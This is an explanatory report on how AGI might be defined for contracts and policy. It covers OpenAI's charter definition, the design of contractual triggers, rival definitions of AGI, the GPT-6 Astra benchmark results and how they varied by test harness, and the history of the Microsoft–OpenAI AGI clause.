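# Defining AGI in contracts and policy, and whether a coding agent could prove it has arrived

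## What is an AGI threshold, and who would need one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems that do one thing, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be, which people to compare the systems with, and what test would show that a system qualifies. An AGI threshold is a point in the development of such systems at which something else changes, such as a licence ending, a payment falling due, or a company taking on a new duty. The best-known example appeared from 2019 until April 2026 in the agreements between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which financed much of OpenAI's growth.

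### The term and OpenAI's charter

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on new military technology. A few years later, a small circle of AI researchers around Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg came up with it independently, and Goertzel co-edited a book with that title in 2007. For some time after that, it was mainly specialists who used the term. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, credits the company with bringing AGI into the mainstream before any such technology existed.

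In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter stating that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new wording on 10 April and described it as a wish to make machines smarter than people. An older copy of OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also uses that looser sense, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet the looser definition but not the charter's if it outscored people in every written exam but could not nurse a patient or wire a house.

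The charter definition leaves its main terms open. "Highly autonomous" means that the system works without a person directing each step, but OpenAI did not say how autonomous it must be. "Humans" could mean the average worker or the best specialist. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages, and the results would differ. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reduces the definition to two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do that work unsupervised. This is a fair summary of the definition's intent, but it gives no way to measure either requirement.

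Journalists who repeat the definition often change it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work "as well as or better than" humans, which requires a wider range of work but a lower level of performance. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, quotes the definition correctly but then paraphrases it as outperforming "most humans", so "most" applies to the people instead of the work. Such changes are harmless in a news story, but in a contract any of them could shift by years the date on which AGI counts as reached.

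### What a trigger consists of

A trigger is an event that, once established, changes the rights or duties of the parties to a contract or of anyone subject to a rule. Lawyers and financiers have long experience with triggers. Reuters gives an example from biotechnology, in which a large drug company wants to buy a small one whose main asset is an experimental treatment. They cannot agree on a price because the seller believes in the drug and the buyer has doubts. The buyer therefore pays part of the price now and the rest only if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the treatment by a set date.

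That clause has four parts. The definition is the approval of a named drug by a named date. The evidence is the FDA's decision, which both companies can look up. The decider is the FDA, which gains nothing from the price. The consequence is the second payment, which does not depend on the buyer and seller agreeing about how good the drug is.

Any one part can fail while the others work, as catastrophe bonds show. An insurer that fears a rare and enormous loss sells bonds to outside investors, who collect regular payments and lose money if the disaster happens. In the early deals the consequence was clear enough, but the definition of the triggering event was opaque. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) fought its bondholders for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can read off an instrument, such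 as wind speed at a specified location, which leaves less to argue about than total industry losses or a government's declaration of emergency.

A clear measure like this can fail to match the actual damage. A storm can flatten a town while the gauge stays below the limit, or push the gauge over the limit and do little harm. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. The parties accept it because they would rather have a measure that is easy to read but slightly wrong than one that is right but ends in court.

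The charter itself contains a trigger. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested, as a typical condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Of the same four parts, the consequence is dramatic and fairly clear, but the other three are weak. The definition is the open one quoted above, the evidence would be a forecast, and OpenAI named nobody to make that forecast. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

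### The same word in a mission and in a contract

The charter definition works well enough as a statement of purpose. Engineers can work towards AGI, and donors can support the work, without knowing on which day it will arrive. Vagueness may even help. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a technology with loosely described uses attracts many kinds of researcher and investor, and that belief in it can survive a disappointment because its promoters can restate the promise. Promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin can't do this, so failure is harder to recover from. Belsunces Gonçalves sees this as a reason for suspicion, since promises that nobody can check keep money flowing and help private companies escape democratic control. The vagueness is therefore harmless only in the sense that no payment or right depends on the definition.

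An agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the sentence in OpenAI's charter, as Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Before OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the condition, Reuters reported that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue and that AGI would essentially end the payments. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites an expected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026. A fifth of that is roughly $7 billion a year, which gives an idea of how much the definition of AGI could be worth to either company.

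The two chief executives also used different tests. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed such claims as benchmark hacking and proposed 10 per cent growth in the world economy as the test instead. OpenAI had an interest in an easy standard because it stood to keep revenue that it would otherwise share with Microsoft, which had an interest in a hard standard for the same reason. Both men may well have been sincere, but a contract has to work even if they are not.

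The condition had gone by the time OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from the technology site The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard points out that OpenAI made no formal claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

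Altman had been blunter a few days earlier, reportedly calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). When Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Astra met one or two of the ten points on Marcus's own list.

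This argument was about words, and it did not change Microsoft's licence or its share of revenue. A year earlier, lawyers would have checked the contract if the same executive had made the same remark.

### Who needs a threshold

The people who need an AGI threshold are those whose money, rights or duties depend on one. Three bodies recur in this history:

- The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, sits above the commercial business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and answers for a mission that has AGI as its object.
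- Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in all, and held roughly 27 per cent of the company after the 2025 reorganisation.
- Amazon made a large contribution to a $110 billion fundraising in early 2026, and part of that money, according to press reports that Reuters relays, could hang on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

Governments have a related need, since a law that imposes duties on the makers of very capable systems must identify those systems, though not necessarily by using the word AGI. OpenAI itself has moved towards other measures. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published on 26 April, repeated OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit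 all of humanity, this time without defining AGI. The next day OpenAI announced the new terms with Microsoft, under which its payments no longer depend on technological progress.

### Benchmarks, coding agents and harnesses

One way to make the term usable would be to replace its broad definition with a narrow, observable event, as the bond issuers did with the wind gauge. In June 2025, press reports raised one such possibility, that OpenAI might declare AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Nobody publicly specified which programmer or what test. Readers need three terms to judge this idea.

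A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. The score measures how well a system does on those tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the tester puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and reach the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, a rival developer, stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Researchers may use the word for a system that merely calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps or one that adapts over time, although each calls for a different kind of evaluation. In this report, a coding agent is an AI system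 that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps towards a goal that someone gives it. Asked to fix a bug, it searches the program's files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. An ordinary chatbot that returns code for the user to paste in does only the writing.

The model needs a harness to do any of this. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Forlini describes it simply as a set of tools for completing the task, but memory can matter as much. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which discards a model's internal reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a custom harness that let it keep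 its reasoning from one move to the next.

If a contract had set the bar at 90 per cent on this benchmark without naming a harness, each side would have had a reasonable case about whether the bar had been met. Of the four parts of a trigger, a benchmark improves the evidence but not the definition, and someone still has to set the test conditions and decide whether the parties have kept to them. ARC Prize itself declined to treat the 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI, reasoning that the environments are closed and bound by rules in a way that the real world is not.

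A coding test is attractive because software is valuable work and a machine can check much of it automatically. But software is one occupation among many, and the charter definition refers to most work. The reported idea therefore raises the questions of whether a contract can make money and legal rights depend on a term with no agreed test, and whether passing a coding test would be adequate evidence that the term had been met.

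## Why do careful definitions of AGI give different answers about the same system?

Whether a coding test, or any other test, could show that AGI has arrived depends on the definition of AGI. Researchers have defined it by at least four things: the paid work a system could take over, the range of tasks on which it matches people, its profile of mental abilities, and how quickly it learns something new. One system can do well on some of these and badly on others, so two careful people can look at the same results and disagree about whether it is AGI.

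### Paid work

The charter definition depends only on what work a system can do in an economy, not on how the system thinks or learns. Four of its terms can be read in more than one way.

"Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree. A coding agent that works alone for six hours and then asks a person to approve the result is more autonomous than a chatbot, but less autonomous than an employee who notices and repairs a fault that nobody mentioned. OpenAI did not state whether an AGI must choose its own goals, or how often it may ask for help. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a public dispute. OpenAI's charter gets a middling mark on this point because it includes autonomy without a condition that a judge could check.

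"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program may write slightly worse prose than a professional at a thousandth of the price, which makes it a better choice for a hotel menu but a worse one for a treaty. "Outperform" also means doing better than humans, not just matching them, but people who borrow the definition often drop this requirement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, describes its definition as similar to the charter's. But it counts work "at or above human level" and emphasises task performance over the independent pursuit of goals, so a system could meet the report's definition well before it met OpenAI's.

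Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Sixty do care, building and shop work for $30,000 a year each, and forty do office work for $90,000 each. A system that outperforms every office worker and nobody else covers 40 per cent of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages ($3.6 million of $5.4 million). It therefore meets the "most" threshold by pay but not by headcount, and the charter doesn't specify which measure to use.

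"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and ties the definition to changing prices. When a machine does a task cheaply, the task's price falls, and its share of the economy can fall too. People would then shift to work that machines do badly, and that work would make up a growing share of the total. "Most" could therefore stay out of reach however many tasks machines had taken over. Forecasters avoid this problem by measuring against the economy of a fixed date. Aguilera Briones cites one such threshold, the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers adopt the system.

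Forecasts vary widely with the wording, even within this family of definitions. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same definition differently can also move the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Economic definitions track something people care about. Their weakness, as Aguilera Briones points out, is that economic value is not a mental property. An employer may replace a worker with something less able because it is cheaper, and a machine may equal people at tasks nobody pays for.

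### Performance and breadth

A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured ability directly in *Levels of AGI* (2023). In the conference version, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain that they reviewed earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists these in a summary of the paper:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system need not think as people do.
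2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks. The latter include learning new skills. Physical tasks are not necessary.
4. Judge potential, not deployment.
5. Aim for ecological validity, which means testing tasks that people value in real life.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

This framework judges a system by its potential rather than its economic effects. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* explains that demonstrating the required performance should be enough. A system could therefore count as AGI in a laboratory without having replaced any workers.

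The framework itself is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The general column looked like this in 2023:

| Level | Performance required | General systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Services that pass tasks to people online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
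| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

*Levels of AGI* listed examples at every level in its column for narrow systems, with the chess computer Deep Blue at Virtuoso and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Superhuman. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a system can reach a higher level on the grid while people direct every step. Aguilera Briones reports that the DeepMind team regarded Competent AGI as the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

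This framework has no fixed set of tests, and somebody must still decide which tasks make up the "wide range". One model can also occupy two cells, because the same chatbot may be Competent at short essays but only Emerging overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems of about 2024 reach "Emerging AGI" on this scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the same framework but reports that current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and not any level of genuine AGI. The published grid supports the first reading, since the DeepMind team put ChatGPT in the general column, but the discrepancy shows that people can easily draw different conclusions from the same grid. OpenAI also had a levels paper, "Five Levels", which it did not publish.

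### A profile of mental abilities

Psychologists have studied general intelligence in people for more than a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about the same phrase largely without consulting them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That theory came from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

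The paper uses the theory to define ten domains worth 10 per cent each. It scores a system in each domain with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, then adds up the results. A score of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
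| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means that neither could retain new information the way a person remembers the gist of yesterday's film or a correction from last week. The tests leave out movement and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, so a perfect score would not show that a system could do most jobs, and a low score would not show that it couldn't do many of them.

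Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would score nine points across those two domains, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information counts as being on the way to general intelligence. This is a good objection to reading 57 per cent as "more than halfway there", but a weaker one to the definition itself, because a system must score full marks in every domain to reach 100 per cent, whatever the weights.

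A more serious difficulty is that psychologists validated the tests on people, which Aguilera Briones notes cannot show that an item measures the same ability in a language model. A person who repeats a long list of digits is using working memory, whereas a model may still have the list in its input. The definition also specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and testers are invited to assess them by hand with the best evaluations available. This guards against models that have memorised the answers, but it allows two honest testers to arrive at different totals.

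### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects performance as a measure of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A chess program that has played ten million games and a child who has played two hundred might be equally strong, but on Chollet's measure the child is far more intelligent.

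Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same reasoning in November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took the announcement as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that AI still could not fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Musk was judging how difficult the achievement was, while LeCun was judging how much practice an ordinary skill requires. One of LeCun's critics made the fair point that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, so learning efficiency depends on when one starts counting.

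The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private problems in the second version. The third version replaced the grids with the game-like environments described above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Critics suspect that the tests measure only skill at one kind of puzzle. Defenders point out that the puzzles vary widely and that ordinary people can solve them, so a failure probably indicates a real gap in ability.

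Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a purely mathematical measure, universal intelligence, in 2007, well before Legg helped to write *Levels of AGI*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, that gives out rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones. The formula doesn't compare the agent with humans or set a threshold, and nobody can calculate it exactly because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. It is useful as an ideal for judging practical tests, but a contract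 could not use it.

### The case against any single threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would give up the search for a dividing line. They argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone. A nuclear explosion is an observable event with immediate consequences, but no particular level of AI ability brings a sudden change in the economy or in security. The effects arrive over years, as companies and public bodies reorganise their work, so a laboratory's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. A contract can supply a reason, because the parties can agree that money or rights will change hands on the day of the announcement. In that case the sudden change comes entirely from the contract, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument becomes a reason to choose a different event.

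Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus and hides choices about which abilities are worth building. The definitions they collect vary widely. Gary Marcus's requires flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires AI to perform every cognitive skill better than the smartest people.

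Refusing to draw a line doesn't help someone who must decide whether a payment is due. Clear definitions would not end the argument either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, still reach very different conclusions after agreeing on definitions.

### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much the answer depends on the definition, using the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording is Aguilera Briones's own, reconstructed from the public debate of 2023 to 2025, and the evidence used to judge the claim comes from the same years, before the models of 2026.

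Only the loosest definition supported the claim of AGI. It counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people, so whoever makes the claim can choose favourable ones. *Levels of AGI* placed the systems it assessed at Emerging. The ability profile did not support the claim because of gaps in memory, and neither did the ARC-AGI results, where the best score was 24 per cent. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that machines had replaced labour on a large scale, and the researchers who reject thresholds deliberately offer no verdict.

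Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match such an adult in every domain, but the claim is that a system beats such an adult at many individual tasks. A system could do the latter, which would be impressive, and still fall short of the adult in some domains.

Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, but acknowledges this and asks independent scorers to repeat the exercise. The only definition that supported the claim is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common phrasings, so the exercise cannot show how many serious researchers would have accepted the claim. The main finding is more robust than the scoring because the Emerging label, the profile with its zeros and the 24 per cent figure all come from other people's published work.

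### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman greeted with talk of an "AGI era", is much stronger than the systems in Aguilera Briones's exercise, but the definitions still give different answers about whether it is AGI.

The evidence is best for skill acquisition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the custom harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter and which also condenses long histories, Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96 per cent of levels. With the standard harness, it carried forward only the notes that it chose to write. Its headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which is the amount of computation the model may spend thinking. These are the scores for some of the settings:

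| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best result on the standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize regards the standard and adapter results as valid for different purposes. The standard harness is for comparing rival models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize accepts neither result as proof of AGI.

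OpenAI had already argued for the more generous conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its researchers were puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics yet scored so badly, and they found that retaining its reasoning and condensing its history raised its score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that any developer can use these features. It also points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol used a different harness for each model. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

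A good harness can raise other models' scores too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its software took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95 per cent, against an official score of 30.16. The vendor was measuring its own product, but anyone who takes Astra's 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI would have to explain why Opus 5 is not AGI too. On ARC Prize's definition, Astra has learned one kind of task as efficiently as people do, given a suitable memory, but nobody has shown that it can acquire *any* skill that way.

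Astra probably still doesn't qualify as AGI under the ability profile, because of its memory. In an April 2026 interview, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. This is only indirect evidence, since he spoke five months before Astra appeared. Astra's supporters could reply that it wrote itself excellent notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tests to reveal weaknesses that such strategies hide, just as a memory test reveals severe amnesia in a patient who keeps a careful diary.

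*Levels of AGI* gives a less certain answer. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and few skilled adults could approach that score. The Next Web reports that on a knowledge test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate (a measure of confident false answers) was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for Sol. An assessor could reasonably rate Astra Competent or above using a list of tasks heavy in mathematics and programming, but could leave it at Emerging using tasks where a confident error does serious harm.

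Whether Astra meets the charter definition is unclear, but the evidence leans towards no. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives OpenAI's own figure of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business tasks across several applications, and reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol on a test of work from 44 occupations. Without people's scores on the same tasks, these results can't show whether Astra outperforms humans. They do make it hard to call Astra "highly autonomous" across most paid work, and they don't cover physical jobs.

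The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, which leaves open whether a company may combine the abilities of several models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI credited a proposed proof of a famous problem in fluid mathematics to a stronger internal model and used Astra only to formalise and check it. Because its comparison is about Astra, the paper treats the proof as evidence about OpenAI's technology in general.

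The consultancy Forrester nevertheless answered yes. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses Forrester's own four-stage scheme, in which first-stage AGI acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". This is a much weaker standard than the charter's, which covers most work and requires a high degree of autonomy. Forrester and a sceptic could therefore agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

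### Contested concepts and stipulated meanings

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an "essentially contested concept", such as democracy, in 1956. Such a concept both describes and praises, so competent people keep disagreeing about its proper use and evidence cannot settle the matter. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence": the word is a compliment, the quality has many parts, new cases lead people to revise the concept, and rival users know that they are rivals. Gallie also required the disputants to recognise a common exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. Human beings are the obvious candidate, since Hendrycks and colleagues call them the only existing example of general intelligence. The disputants agree on this exemplar but disagree about whether humans qualify because of their work, their range, their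 mental profile or their way of learning.

Gallie's idea explains why better models have not ended the argument, but it does not imply that evidence never can. Under all the measurable definitions, a pocket calculator is not AGI, and a machine that learned any job as fast as a person, remembered it and then did it better would be. The definitions give different answers about systems in between, and a contract that takes effect when AGI is *first* reached depends on those answers.

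A lawyer might reply that none of this matters, because the parties can stipulate a meaning. A lease can define "summer" as 1 June to 31 August even if people disagree about when summer begins, and a contract could define "AGI" as a given score on a named test with a named harness. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) shows how exact such definitions can be by tying labels such as "Baby AGI" and "Full AGI" to numerical conditions. A lower level, "Self-Improving AI", requires a measured gain in capability per unit of resource for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The auditor publishes a key constant before the audit begins, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

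A contract clause can use a contested word and still be enforceable if it says what the word means. Much of the trouble with using the charter definition in a contract is that it leaves the meaning unspecified. But a definition the parties stipulate may not match what they cared about. Forrester described ARC-AGI-3 as going from "unsolvable" to solved in six months. If two companies had defined AGI in the spring of 2026 as a 95 per cent score on that benchmark, with any harness, the condition would have been met by early September, even though the organisation that built the benchmark said the result was not AGI.

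Parties who stipulate a definition also have to negotiate it. A party that gains from AGI being declared early will want an easy test and the other will want a hard one, so a vague phrase may be the only wording both will sign. Even if they agree on a test, it binds only them. Courts, regulators and newspapers can still use the word differently, and a company that has met its own contractual definition of AGI can't expect the public to accept that AGI exists.

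## How did the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI work, and why was it dropped?

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract took its vague definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's charter. The companies added a profit test in 2023 and an expert panel in 2025, and on 27 April 2026 they agreed terms under which reaching AGI changes nothing. They summarised the later versions in public announcements, but the earlier ones are known mostly from leaks and a trial, and the accounts conflict in places.

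### The 2019 contract

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power. It said in its announcement of the partnership that selling a product, the obvious way to raise the money, would mean changing its focus. Instead, it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a term that already excluded AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them.

The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the trial over Elon Musk's claim that his co-founders had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

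The contract's definition of AGI uses "a system" instead of the charter's "systems". In a dispute, Microsoft could have argued that one system had to do most economically valuable work by itself, so a model good at law and another good at engineering would not count together. OpenAI could have answered that several models running under one piece of software are one system. The contract kept the charter's other ambiguous terms, "highly autonomous", "humans" and "most".

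OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. The aim was to stop a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

A board is an odd choice to judge its own company's success, but OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined how the arrangement might end. The board would pay investors the limited return they had agreed to, part ways with them, and run its superintelligence for everyone's benefit. The investors would complain bitterly but have no legal recourse.

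The board did not stay as independent of Microsoft as that account requires. In November 2023 it fired Altman, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. Bret Taylor, the foundation's chairman, testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments, but Microsoft had still helped choose the people who could end its rights.

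The accounts also leave unclear how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void" on AGI, which suggests that it would have lost all of those rights. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests a smaller loss, since a model that OpenAI built before reaching AGI would still be a pre-AGI technology afterward. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models and lost rights only to later ones. The older models would not have held their value for long, though, because customers move to the newest model within months.

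Microsoft accepted the clause because hardly anyone expected it to matter. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### Sufficient AGI

By 2023 the clause was harder to dismiss. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and Microsoft was preparing to invest a further $10 billion. Microsoft also had a strong reason to want secure access to OpenAI's technology. In an April 2022 email, which Musk's lawyers presented at the trial, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* IBM had built its personal computer in the 1980s but bought the operating system from Microsoft, which then became the more important company.

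The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft more than the previous one. Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft had exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and could place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI for the first three years, which Nadella acknowledged would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

The agreement also contained a second threshold, "sufficient AGI". At that time, OpenAI's investors could claim its profits only up to a maximum, and the rest was to go to the nonprofit. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits investors could claim, even if it had not yet earned them. But Microsoft had to approve the method the board used to decide this.

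The profit test makes some sense. If OpenAI's technology could earn investors everything they were due, they would have little reason to complain when the nonprofit took control of it. The test also shifts the dispute from what intelligence is to how much money the technology can make, which is easier to measure.

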